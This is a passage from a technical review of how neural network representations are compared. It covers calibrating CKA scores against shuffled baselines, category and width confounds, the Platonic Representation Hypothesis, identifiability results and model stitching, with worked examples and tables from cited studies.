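5. If the original score is above the threshold, the calibrated score is (score − threshold)/(1 − threshold). Otherwise it is 0.

To correct for a search over layers, the researcher applies the same random order to every layer of the second network in each shuffle and records the highest score over all layer pairs. Steps 2 to 5 then use these maxima. Calibrating each pair separately and then picking the best doesn't remove the inflation caused by the search. With 200 shuffles, linear CKA took only about 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an old graphics card.

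Suppose two layers of 4,096 units have a CKA of 0.90 on 1,000 prompts, and the threshold from shuffling is 0.81. The calibrated score is (0.90 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81) = 0.47. With 40,000 prompts and a threshold of 0.10, the same CKA would give a calibrated score of 0.89.

Networks A and B from the previous section had a CKA of 0.9999 on four inputs. Four inputs have only 24 possible orders, so we can check them all. Eight of them, including the original, keep the same two pairs of inputs together and score at least 0.9999, so the *p*-value is 1/3 and the calibrated score is 0. With 1,000 inputs that followed the same pattern, shuffled scores would be around 0.001 and the calibrated score would be 0.9999 again, even though the networks would still disagree on half the inputs. The score would stay high because shuffling corrects for accidental agreement, and A and B really do share the property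 *t*.

The procedure also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. Activations from neighbouring words in a text are not, so a researcher would have to keep them together when shuffling.

### Inputs that fall into obvious categories

Category can serve as *t*. If half the images show dogs and half show cars, any competent image classifier will separate the two groups, and the difference between the groups may account for much of the variance in its activations.

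Suppose two networks agree on which images are dogs and which are cars, and on nothing else. Each has one direction that separates the two categories, with variance 10, and ten directions that distinguish images within each category, with variance 1 each, so category accounts for half the total variance. By the principal-component formula, the numerator of CKA is 10 × 10 = 100 and the denominator is 100 + 10 = 110. The score is therefore 0.91, although it would be 0 if computed on dogs alone.

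In 2026, the Re-Align workshop on comparing representations ran a competition. One track asked for 1,000 images on which the representations of about 141 vision models would differ as much as possible, measured by one minus their average CKA. *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* won using only photographs of dogs and their wild relatives. It started from 6,250 photographs of 118 dog breeds and 7 wild species, and searched for the 1,000 that gave the lowest CKA among 25 stand-in models. The average CKA across the full set of models was about 0.45. Ordinary photographs of dogs would probably give a higher CKA, since the search chose these images to lower it.

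*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026), which reports winning entries to both tracks, argues that on images from many categories CKA mostly measures whether the models can do the same task. In the other track, which was to find the models that agree most, the winning entry used small convolutional networks, an older design for images, rather than the Vision Transformers that recent work had favoured. The paper attributes this to small networks having no room for representations of their own and so relying on the categories that the task requires. CKA can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that small networks have fewer ways to solve the task and so actually share more steps.

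Agreement on categories is relevant to whether two networks sort images alike, but it is weak evidence that they do so by the same steps, because any network that performs the task well will show it. Calibrating the score against ordinary shuffling does not fix this, because shuffling mixes dogs with cars and so removes category agreement from the baseline. Shuffling only within categories would keep that agreement in the baseline, and the calibrated score would then count only finer agreement. These results come from vision models, but a set of prompts that mixes recipes, computer code and French would presumably affect language models in the same way.

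### Shifted inputs and small components

Earlier critics of CKA had shown that it can change a lot when the network's behaviour doesn't, and barely change when useful information disappears. In *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) altered representations to change CKA substantially while largely preserving the network's function. They found that CKA is sensitive to moving a subset of the inputs. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Davari's team could even set the scores between several layers to values chosen in advance.

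Without the category direction, the two networks in the dog and car example have only their ten within-category directions. They share none of these, so their CKA on 1,000 inputs is about 0.01. If we move 50 of the inputs 15 units along a new direction in both networks, that direction has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 × 15² = 10.7, and CKA rises to 10.7²/(10.7² + 10) = 0.92. Neither network's output changes if the next layer ignores the new direction. Moving the 50 inputs in only one of two initially identical networks lowers CKA from 1 to 0.28.

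Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether similarity measures detect damage to a layer. They took the last layer of a BERT model and deleted its principal components one at a time, starting with the smallest. At each stage they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to tell whether a sentence was positive or negative. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletions, with chance at 50%. They counted a measure as having detected the damage once it gave a larger difference between the damaged layer and the original than between the original and the same layer of a BERT trained from another random seed.

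| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

PWCCA did best here but failed a second test. When Ding's team compared two BERTs from different seeds, PWCCA rated the seventh layer of one as less similar to the seventh layer of the other than to any other layer in its own network. CKA did well on this test. A useful measure has to respond to changes that matter and ignore those that don't, and each of these measures did only one of the two.

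*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) gives a mathematical reason why Procrustes distance was a reasonable compromise. In CKA, the effect of changing one component depends on the square of its variance, but in a close relative of Procrustes distance it depends on the variance itself. Large components therefore dominate that measure much less.

Ding and colleagues then built a larger benchmark of 30,480 examples to test whether bigger differences in score went with bigger differences in what networks could do. Procrustes distance performed consistently well. The measures were sometimes informative about accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of input, but in one group of comparisons none did better than chance. Klabunde's survey also describes a later study in which CKA and Procrustes distance both tracked function better than the CCA measures, and another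 in which no measure was consistently best.

The deletion test is limited because a probe can show that a layer contains information about sentiment even if the rest of the network does not use it. Some of the components that had little effect on the CKA score may also be ones that BERT does not use.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These problems affect a prominent claim about neural networks in general. In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the models have different designs and learn from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

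Their main evidence came from comparing vision models with language models. They took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, gave each image to a vision model and its caption to a language model, and compared the activations, keeping the highest similarity score over all pairs of layers. Language models that predicted text better were more similar to the vision models. The trend appeared both in measures that use the whole geometry, such as CKA, and in measures that use only nearest neighbours.

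This design has both sources of chance inflation. By the formula above, a vision layer with 1,024 units would score 0.50 by chance against a language layer of the same size, and 0.67 against one with 8,192 units. Larger language models would therefore look more similar to vision models even if the two had learned nothing in common.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs) and calibrated the scores for both width and the search over layers. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's capability.

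| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration removed most of the evidence that whole-geometry similarity grows with capability, although linear CKA still had a correlation of 0.45. Debiased CKA had a correlation of 0.65 before calibration, probably in part because debiasing doesn't correct for picking the best layers. After calibration, all 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure.

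The models also agreed more on which inputs are close together than on how close they are. Gröger's team tested this with a version of CKA whose RBF kernel counts only very close inputs. The raw scores were near 1 but fell to about zero after calibration, and for most model pairs they were no better than chance. A very narrow kernel makes each input similar only to itself, so the two matrices again agreed mainly on the diagonal.

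They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, named after Plato's student, in which networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They describe it as a refinement, because two networks with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbourhoods. The part of the original evidence that used nearest neighbours holds almost unchanged. The same pattern appeared when they compared video models with language models.

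*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the word "local", arguing that the earlier comparison changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and record only which inputs are related, while CKA is global and also uses the sizes of the similarities. To separate the two, the paper adds a global measure that records only which inputs are related. The measure uses each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs. With 1,024 inputs the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the fraction of links that the two networks' trees share.

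After calibration, this score also rose with capability on the same 204 pairs, and its rank correlation with the nearest-neighbour score was 0.968. You et al. conclude that models converge on global relationships as well as local ones.

They then made both measures stricter by weighting each shared link according to how well the two networks agreed on its length. The weight is

exp(−|log *D*₁ − log *D*₂|/*τ*)

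where *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the link's lengths in the two networks, after rescaling, and a smaller *τ* demands closer agreement. For a link 10% longer in one network than in the other, the weight is 0.91 at *τ* = 1 and 0.39 at *τ* = 0.1, and almost zero at *τ* = 0.01.

| *τ* | Nearest-neighbour score retained | Spanning-tree score retained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
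| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter weight must lower the scores, so the drop alone is weak evidence. The scores also rose less with capability as *τ* fell, at both scales, which is more informative. The two teams agree that models converge much more on which inputs belong together than on the distances between them.

The evidence for global convergence is less secure, because a spanning tree is partly a local measure. If no two distances are equal, the tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. One link can be the nearest-neighbour link of at most two inputs, so these links make up at least half of the tree. A high correlation between the two scores is therefore unsurprising. As You and colleagues note, the tree captures only one form of global structure.

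Neither result is much evidence yet of shared computation. Both teams shuffled the captions across the whole set of images, so their calibrated scores still include agreement that comes from topic alone. A vision model that groups pictures of churches and a language model that groups captions about churches will share neighbours even if they compute the grouping differently. Shuffling captions only among images on the same topic would show how much agreement remains once topic is accounted for.

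## How far a network's representation fixes what it computes

Calibration can show that two networks share more than chance would produce, but not that they use what they share in the same way. A network's outputs depend on both its activations and its readout, and a change in one can cancel a change in the other.

### Linear networks with the same outputs

Braun and colleagues worked out in full how far the representation fixes the computation in a linear network with one hidden layer. The network multiplies an input *x* by a weight matrix *W*₁ to get the hidden activations *h* = *W*₁*x*, then multiplies *h* by a second matrix *W*₂ to get the output. Because the network is linear, the weights affect the output only through their product *W*₂*W*₁.

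As in the argument for CCA, the second layer can undo any invertible linear map of the hidden activations. Replacing *W*₁ by *QW*₁ and *W*₂ by *W*₂*Q*⁻¹, for any invertible matrix *Q*, therefore leaves the output the same. The similarity of inputs *i* and *j* is the dot product of their hidden activations. It was *x*ᵢᵀ*W*₁ᵀ*W*₁*x*ⱼ and becomes

*x*ᵢᵀ*W*₁ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*QW*₁*x*ⱼ

If *Q* only rotates or reflects, *Q*ᵀ*Q* is the identity matrix and nothing changes. Any other *Q* can alter the similarity matrix.

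Suppose two inputs have hidden activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). Let *Q* add each input's second activation to its first. The activations become (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.71. The new readout subtracts the second activation from the first and then applies the old readout, so the outputs stay the same. Networks A and C in the four-input example, whose CKA was 0.02, also differ by a change of this kind.

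A network's hidden layer can also carry input information that the task doesn't need, as long as the readout ignores it or cancels it out. Braun's team sorted the weights that reach the lowest possible training error into four classes by how much of this freedom they leave.

| Class | Condition, besides lowest training error | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | none | almost free |
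| Least-squares solutions | smallest product *W*₂*W*₁ | almost free |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | smallest total of squared hidden activations and squared readout weights | fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | smallest total of squared weights in both layers | fixed by the training data |

The least-squares condition restricts only the product of the two matrices, which *Q* doesn't change. The two minimum-norm conditions restrict the sizes of the factors. Stretching the hidden layer increases the factors' total size, so these conditions allow only rotations and reflections, which don't affect the similarity matrix.

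Braun and colleagues compared solutions to a task in which a network learns where each item belongs in a tree of categories. They found a general solution that solved the task even though its hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant. In a minimum representation-norm solution, items that were close in the tree had similar activations. The similarity matrix of a minimum weight-norm solution reflected both the tree and the statistics of the inputs.

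Even a fixed similarity matrix doesn't determine the outputs. The least-squares map from inputs to outputs factors as *USV*ᵀ, where *V* gives directions in the input, *S* scales them and *U* maps them to outputs. For minimum weight-norm solutions, the similarity between the representations of inputs *i* and *j* is *x*ᵢᵀ*VSV*ᵀ*x*ⱼ, which doesn't contain *U*. Two lenders' networks can therefore have identical similarity matrices even if one approves exactly the applicants the other rejects.

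The team also compared networks as they drifted at random among equally good solutions. RSA scores involving least-squares solutions fluctuated unpredictably, even between networks that computed the same function. Scores between minimum-norm solutions of the same class stayed constant. When the researchers used linear regression to predict one network's activations from another's, the fit depended more on the classes of the two solutions than on whether the networks computed the same function.

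### Which solutions noise favours

Real networks may not use all this freedom. Braun's team asked whether some practical advantage would push networks towards what they call task-specific solutions, in which the task determines the similarity matrix.

Accuracy on new data gives no such push, because it depends only on the product *W*₂*W*₁. Robustness to input noise doesn't either. If each input number carries random noise with variance *σ*², the expected error rises by

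(*σ*²/2) ‖*W*₂*W*₁‖²

which again depends only on the product. Least-squares solutions minimise it, and their similarity matrices are almost free.

Noise in the weights has a different effect. With suitably scaled noise in both matrices, the expected error is, apart from a constant,

(‖*H*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖²) / 2*P*

where *H* contains the hidden activations for the *P* training inputs. Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this, so robustness to weight noise forces the network into a task-specific representation.

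Two networks can compute the same function but differ in how much errors in their weights affect the output. Suppose a network with a single hidden unit has to copy its input, so that *w*₁*w*₂ = 1, and the input is 1. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each weight give an expected squared error of 0.01(*w*₁² + *w*₂²) + 0.0001. This is 0.02 if both weights are 1, but 1.00 if *w*₁ = 10 and *w*₂ = 0.1. Noise in the input affects the output identically in both cases.

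The *Q* argument doesn't carry over directly to a network with a nonlinear rule, because mixing the units before the rule changes what comes out of it. Braun and colleagues used other changes that leave such a network's outputs the same:

- multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number;
- duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies;
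- adding units whose outgoing weights are zero;
- changing incoming weights in directions that never occur in the training inputs, which preserves the outputs on the training data.

Researchers trained networks with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, starting from small weights. Training produced task-specific representations, but further changes to the networks could replace the similarity matrix with one unrelated to the task. In a separate demonstration, they rearranged the activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted digit for any training image.

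The noise results also largely carried over. Input noise harmed only the networks with altered weights in the unused input directions. Weight noise harmed the rescaled networks and those with added or duplicated units more than the originals, though duplicating units averaged out some of the noise.

Braun et al. point out that gradient descent from small starting weights tends to find solutions with small weights, so contrived representations such as the elephants may be rare in practice. This is a good reason to expect similarity scores between normally trained networks to be more informative than the theorems alone suggest. But the theorems don't establish how often ordinary training produces misleading representations, and even a task-specific representation may give very different weights to the properties that the network uses.

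### Equal roles, unequal variance

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) studied this problem in normally trained networks. They trained a four-layer network with 32 binary inputs to compute two features, each with its own output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining inputs were irrelevant. The trained network computed both features perfectly on inputs it had not seen.

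They then calculated how much of the activation variance each feature explained in the layer just before the output. Both features had the same role there, since the final layer only had to read each one off. In their later paper, Lampinen and colleagues put the figures at over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one. If each feature occupied one direction, agreement on the easy feature would therefore count about 100 times as much towards CKA as agreement on the hard one.

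The hard feature was nevertheless just as important to the network's answers. For each feature, the researchers took the difference between the activations predicted when the feature was present and when it was absent. Adding or subtracting a multiple of this difference changed the network's answer about that feature on every test input without changing the other answer, except when the change to the hard feature was extremely large. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a much smaller change than flipping the answer about the easy one.

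Part of the imbalance came from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and that feature's share of the variance kept growing while the network learned the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The other cause was that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways that aren't linear transformations of one another. The researchers therefore also counted the variance explained by all 16 combinations of the four relevant inputs. When they used this broader count and trained on the hard feature first, the gap disappeared.

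What a model learns in fine-tuning comes last, so it may take up little variance and barely affect the model's similarity score with its base model, even if it determines the fine-tuned model's answers. The experiments didn't test this on fine-tuned language models, although small Transformers also tended to represent simpler features more strongly near the output.

Networks don't always favour easy features. In one set of image experiments, networks with residual connections, which let information skip layers, represented shape more strongly than colour, even though they learned shape the most slowly. With moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and Adam, a common training method, networks slightly favoured the hard feature by the end of training. A researcher therefore can't correct a score just by giving more weight to complicated features.

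In the later paper, the team used RSA to compare networks trained on the easy feature, the hard feature or both. Networks trained on both looked very similar to those trained only on the easy feature and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard feature didn't even look very similar to one another, although they computed the same function. In another set, networks trained on several hard tasks looked more like networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs than like others trained on the same hard tasks. Each group had only five networks, but RSA can miss a shared function and can also suggest one that isn't there.

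### Reorganising the units without changing the score

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and recorded a layer of 800 units that feeds directly into the output. To change the internal organisation of some networks, they added a second training objective that pulled together units with the same preferred digit, the digit that activates a unit most. The units in these networks specialised in one digit, whereas the units of an ordinary network respond to several digits in varying degrees. All the networks classified about 98.5% of ordinary digits correctly.

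The researchers measured the organisation by treating each unit as a point whose position depends on how it responds to the inputs, then comparing the shapes of the clouds these points form. The table gives averages over 20 networks of each kind, and the similarity scores are all relative to ordinary networks.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks of specialists |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
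| Linear CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes similarity (1 is a perfect match) | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity in the organisation of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Overlap between the units that different digits rely on | 0.463 | 0.407 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The differences in the first three rows weren't statistically significant, but those in the last three were. RSA and CKA did drop when the researchers made the second objective five times as strong, to 0.90 and 0.94 respectively.

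RSA on Euclidean distances, CKA and Procrustes distance do not change under rotation, although a rotation changes the tuning of individual units. The output layer reads these 800 units linearly, so its weights could undo the rotation and keep every answer the same. Under the definition of shared computation based on interventions, such a difference needn't matter, because a direction in one network could still correspond to a direction in the other.

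Behaviour is the more useful evidence, but here it is weak. The drop on blurred digits was significant only when averaged over the heaviest levels of blur. At individual levels it ranged from about 1 to 5 percentage points and was never significant. The second objective also changed how sharply units responded and how they were connected, so the effect of organisation alone isn't clear, as Bertram and colleagues acknowledge. Their method also hasn't been checked against known differences in how networks compute.

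They also compared random samples of 5% of the cells with the whole population in recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex. The RSA and CKA scores were close to the maximum, even though the retina sample was only about 57 of 1,139 cells. A score near 1 is therefore weak evidence of what the other 95% do.

### What a decoder could extract and what the readout uses

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity on every task derived from the input. This seems to contradict the results above, but the paper gives both kinds of similarity a special meaning.

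Let *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ be two networks' representations of an input *X*, and let *Y* be the correct answer to some task. The conditional mutual information *I*(*Y*; *Z*₂ | *Z*₁) measures how much *Z*₂ adds to what *Z*₁ already reveals about *Y*. The representations are functionally similar for the task if neither adds anything to the other:

*I*(*Y*; *Z*₂ | *Z*₁) = *I*(*Y*; *Z*₁ | *Z*₂) = 0

They are representationally similar if the same holds with *X* in place of *Y*, so that they contain the same information about the input. Now suppose the correct answer is *f*(*X*), a fixed function of the input. Processing *X* can't create information, so

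*I*(*f*(*X*); *Z*₂ | *Z*₁) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*₂ | *Z*₁) = 0

and the same argument works with the two representations exchanged.

This version allows a decoder (a function that reads an answer from the activations) of any complexity. The paper also proves a version for restricted decoders, such as linear ones. In that version, two representations count as similar if maps of the permitted kind convert each into the other without loss. The restriction matters in the four-input example, where a linear decoder can't get *d* from network B's activations but a nonlinear one can, because *d* = *t* × *e*.

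The theorem guarantees that the two networks would give equivalent predictions if each had a readout that extracted all the available information. This is also true of the two lenders with different cut-offs, even though they disagree about some applicants, because a suitable decoder could recover either lender's decision from the credit score they share. Braun's result doesn't conflict with the theorem because it is about the outputs of a network's own readout.

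| Pair of networks | Same information about the input? | Same outputs from their own readouts? | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hidden layer, different readouts | yes | no | 1 |
| Hidden layer multiplied by *Q*, readout by *Q*⁻¹ | yes | yes | can be low |
| One hidden layer keeps extra information that its readout ignores | no | yes | can be low |

The paper tested its claims on 58 image classifiers, with 12,459 comparisons between layers. Its representational score is the share of variance in one layer that a permitted map can predict from the other, using the lower of the values for the two directions. It measured functional similarity by model stitching, which feeds one network's activations through a small trained map into the other's later layers. As the representational score approached 1, so did the probability that the combined network kept more than 95% of the original accuracy.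 High functional similarity was common even when the representational score was low, as the theory predicts.

In fully connected networks, CKA and RSA followed this score closely when the permitted maps were rotations with rescaling (R² of 0.94 for CKA and 0.91 for RSA). The paper calls both measures empirical proxies, and its guarantee doesn't extend to them. Even a CKA of 0.98 doesn't mean that each representation can be rebuilt from the other. All the networks were image classifiers trained on labelled data, and none was a Transformer.

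### When equal outputs force similar representations

The opposite question is whether two networks with the same outputs must have similar representations. Identifiability theory studies how far a model's output probabilities determine its insides. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, examined it for a family of models that includes language models such as GPT-2 as well as ordinary classifiers. These models give output *y* the probability

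*p*(*y*|*x*) = exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*′))

where *f*(*x*) contains the activations of the last hidden layer, *g*(*y*) is a list of weights for that output, and the sum runs over all outputs *y*′. Comparing each output with a reference output *y*₀ removes the denominator:

log *p*(*y*|*x*) − log *p*(*y*₀|*x*) = *f*(*x*) · (*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀))

Suppose a second model, with *f*′ and *g*′, gives exactly the same probabilities. The right-hand sides must then agree for every output. If the last layer has *M* units, choose *M* outputs for which the vectors *g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀) are linearly independent and stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix *G*, with *G*′ for the second model. Then *Gf*(*x*) = *G*′*f*′(*x*), so

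*f*(*x*) = *G*⁻¹*G*′*f*′(*x*)

The two representations differ only by a linear map, which is invertible if the activations vary in all *M* dimensions. This is the same freedom as Braun's *Q*. The proof assumes enough outputs for every direction in the layer to affect some probability, so the layer can't hold information that the readout ignores. GPT-2 meets this condition, with about 50,000 possible outputs and far fewer units in its last layer. CCA would give two such models a score of 1, but their CKA score could still be low.

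Almost equal probabilities don't guarantee that two models' last layers are close to linearly related. The usual measure of the gap between two probability distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the difference in their log probabilities averaged under one of them. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models whose KL divergence becomes arbitrarily small while their last layers stay far from any linear relationship. In one series, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as they increased the length of the output weight vectors, while the average canonical correlation stayed at about 0.001.

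KL divergence gives very little weight to unlikely outputs, but their probabilities help determine the geometry of the last layer. Suppose one model gives an image probabilities of 0.9998 for cat, 0.00019 for dog and 0.00001 for ship, and another swaps the last two. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.0005, even though dog is 19 times as likely as ship under the first model and one-nineteenth as likely under the second.

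The researchers saw something similar in two networks they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The networks had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18. One placed trucks between cars and ships, the other between cars and horses, and their average canonical correlation was 0.55. However, the KL divergence between them was above 1, so their predictions differed despite their nearly equal performance, and they aren't a natural example of the theorem.

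They then defined a stricter distance that compares log probabilities across inputs and outputs, so that unlikely outputs count too. If two models are within *ε* on this distance, the dissimilarity of their last layers (0 for a perfect match) is at most 2*Mε*, where *M* is the number of units in the layer. For a layer of 1,000 units, this bound is useful only if *ε* is below 0.0005. Even the CIFAR-10 networks, with two units in the last layer, weren't close enough for it to apply. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned closer distributions and more similar representations, which suggests that larger models' representations may be more similar than the theorem guarantees.

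All of this concerns the last layer. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that if two networks solve a hard task without redundant units, and their last layers match up to a linear map plus constants, then the networks must match in the same way at every earlier layer. When they match this way at two neighbouring layers, their individual units must also correspond, up to order and scale.

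The second step works because of the nonlinear rule. A unit that replaces negative sums with zero creates a kink in the network's response at the inputs where its sum crosses zero. A linear map can't remove a kink or move it to other inputs. If linear maps connect the two networks both before and after the rule, the kinks must occur at the same inputs, so each used unit in one network has a partner in the other. This is also why a general *Q* works only in linear networks.

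Braun's nonlinear examples don't contradict this argument, since duplicated units and units with no outgoing weight are redundant. The condition is hard for practical networks to meet because they usually have far more units than they need. The theorem guarantees that at least a fraction *m*/*d* of the units match, where *d* is the width of the layer and *m* is the smallest number of used units with which any network of that design can solve the task. If a layer has 4,096 units and the task requires 400, the theorem guarantees a match for only about 10% of the layer's units. There is also no obvious way to calculate *m* for a language model.

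## Model stitching

In model stitching, a researcher joins the early layers of one network, the sender, to the later layers of another, the receiver, and checks whether the hybrid still does the task. If it does, the receiver's later layers can at least use what the sender's early layers compute. Stitching therefore tests both the activations and how later layers use them, whereas RSA and CKA compare only the activations.

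### Building the hybrid

1. Take two trained networks and freeze them, so that their weights no longer change.
2. Cut the sender after layer *i* and keep the part before the cut. Cut the receiver after layer *j* and keep the part after the cut.
3. Insert a small map *T* that turns the sender's activations into a list of numbers of the length the receiver expects.
4. Train *T* and nothing else.
5. Run the hybrid on new inputs and compare its accuracy with the receiver's own.

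Let *S*(*x*) be the sender's activations at layer *i* for an input *x*, let *E*(*x*) be the receiver's own activations at layer *j*, and let *R* stand for the receiver's layers after *j*. The receiver computes *g*(*x*) = *R*(*E*(*x*)), and the hybrid computes

*h*(*x*) = *R*(*T*(*S*(*x*)))

The stitching map has to be simple, because a powerful one could solve the task by itself. Researchers generally use a linear map with a bias term, and apply the same map at every image position in image networks and to every token in Transformers. Even a linear map can have many parameters, since one between two layers of 4,096 units has about 16.8 million weights.

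The choice of layers also matters. Early studies joined layers at the same position in two networks of the same design, but any layer can in principle feed any other. The choice that has caused the most trouble is the training target for *T*:

| Target | What training makes small | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | the error of *h*(*x*) on the task | task loss matching |
| Receiver's outputs | the gap between *h*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) | soft label matching |
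| Receiver's activations | the distance between *T*(*S*(*x*)) and *E*(*x*) | direct matching |

Some papers use the term "task loss matching" for both of the first two targets. Direct matching needs no labels and has an exact least-squares solution, but it doesn't account for what the layers after the cut compute.

### The early results

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 to test whether image networks had learned equivalent representations. According to Csiszárik and colleagues, many of Lenc and Vedaldi's stitched networks came close to the accuracy of the originals. At shallow layers, this could happen even if the network supplying the early layers had been trained on a different task. In 2021, Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak returned to the method. They stitched together networks trained with and without labels, and even a Transformer and a convolutional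 network, and took the results as support for the idea that all successful networks learn roughly the same representations.

Csiszárik's team independently stitched pairs of convolutional networks in the same year, using networks that differed only in their starting weights. A single linear map trained to match the receiver's outputs kept most of the accuracy at every layer they tried. The worst case, just after the first layer of a 20-layer network, reached 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Wider networks stitched better. Fitting the map directly to the receiver's activations worked well at many layers but failed at several others.

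Stitching can detect similarity that CKA misses. In the four-input example, networks A and C have a CKA of only 0.02, but rescaling A's two units turns its activations into C's exactly, and the hybrid gets every answer right. Stitching also has a direction, so if the sender's activations raise the receiver's accuracy, one might conclude that the sender has the better representation. CKA can only show that the two differ.

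Bansal's team also argued that two networks of the same design with very different internal representations would fail to stitch. Later experiments contradicted this.

### Stitching network A into network B

Network A has activations (10*t*, *d*), network B has activations (10*t*, *e*), and each outputs "yes" when its second unit is positive. The result of stitching A into B depends on the target used to train the stitching layer.

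Suppose the correct labels are the ones A gives, which depend on *d*. B alone gets two of the four inputs right. The stitching map can pass A's activations through unchanged, so that B's readout reads *d* where it normally reads *e*. The hybrid then gets all four right. The usual standard would count A and B as fully compatible, even though B never uses *d* on its own.

If the target is B's outputs, the hybrid gets at most three of the four inputs right, because no linear map from A's activations gives the correct sign of *e* on all four.

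A least-squares map fitted to B's activations reproduces 10*t* perfectly but outputs 0 for the second unit, because *e* doesn't correlate with either of A's units. The fit explains 400/404, or 99%, of the variance in B's activations but loses *e*, the feature that determines B's output. The hybrid therefore outputs "no" for every input and matches B on two of the four.

### Stitches between distant layers

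If successful stitching means that two layers perform similar computations, layers at opposite ends of a network should fail to stitch. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small residual networks of 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10, then stitched every block of layers in each network into every block of the others, using the true labels as the target. They expected each sender layer to match one or two nearby layers in the receiver.

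A sender layer stitched well into every receiver layer at a shallower relative depth. These hybrids reached nearly 90% accuracy, compared with a little over 90% for the original networks. Activations from near the end of the sender could enter near the start of the receiver, so the hybrid repeated most of the processing.

The team used untrained networks as a control. Hybrids with an untrained half mostly did badly, so the maps weren't solving the task by themselves. (The exceptions were some stitches near the ends of the networks, where the map had little to undo.)

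Hernandez and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The sender's later layers may still contain the information about the image's category, and the receiver may need nothing else. Or the map may produce activations that are unlike the receiver's normal ones but happen to trigger the right answer. To test the second explanation, they trained other maps to imitate the receiver's activations, then compared how far the outputs of both kinds of map were from those activations. The outputs of the label-trained maps were usually further away, but not by the many orders of magnitude the team had expected, and they drew no conclusion.

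### Activations that the receiver never produces

Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found much stronger evidence for the second explanation in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten residual networks with 8 blocks and ten Vision Transformers with 12 blocks on CIFAR-10, and applied Kornblith's layer-matching test. They also added an easier version that compares a network with itself, where each layer should be most similar to itself. The table gives the percentage of layers each method matched correctly.

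| Method | Same network, residual | Same network, Transformer | Two networks, residual | Two networks, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| Label-trained stitch | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |

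In the Transformers, label-trained stitching rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself in about three out of four cases. Training on the labels caused these errors, because every map started from the direct-matching solution, which never makes them.

To see what the maps had learned, the researchers trained a detector for each layer to tell the receiver's normal activations from those that unrelated images produce. They then scored how well it separated the map's outputs from normal activations, on a scale of 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Most scores for label-trained stitches were close to 1, even though the hybrids' accuracy was mostly excellent. Some maps' outputs moved away from normal activations even when the map joined a layer to itself and started as the identity.

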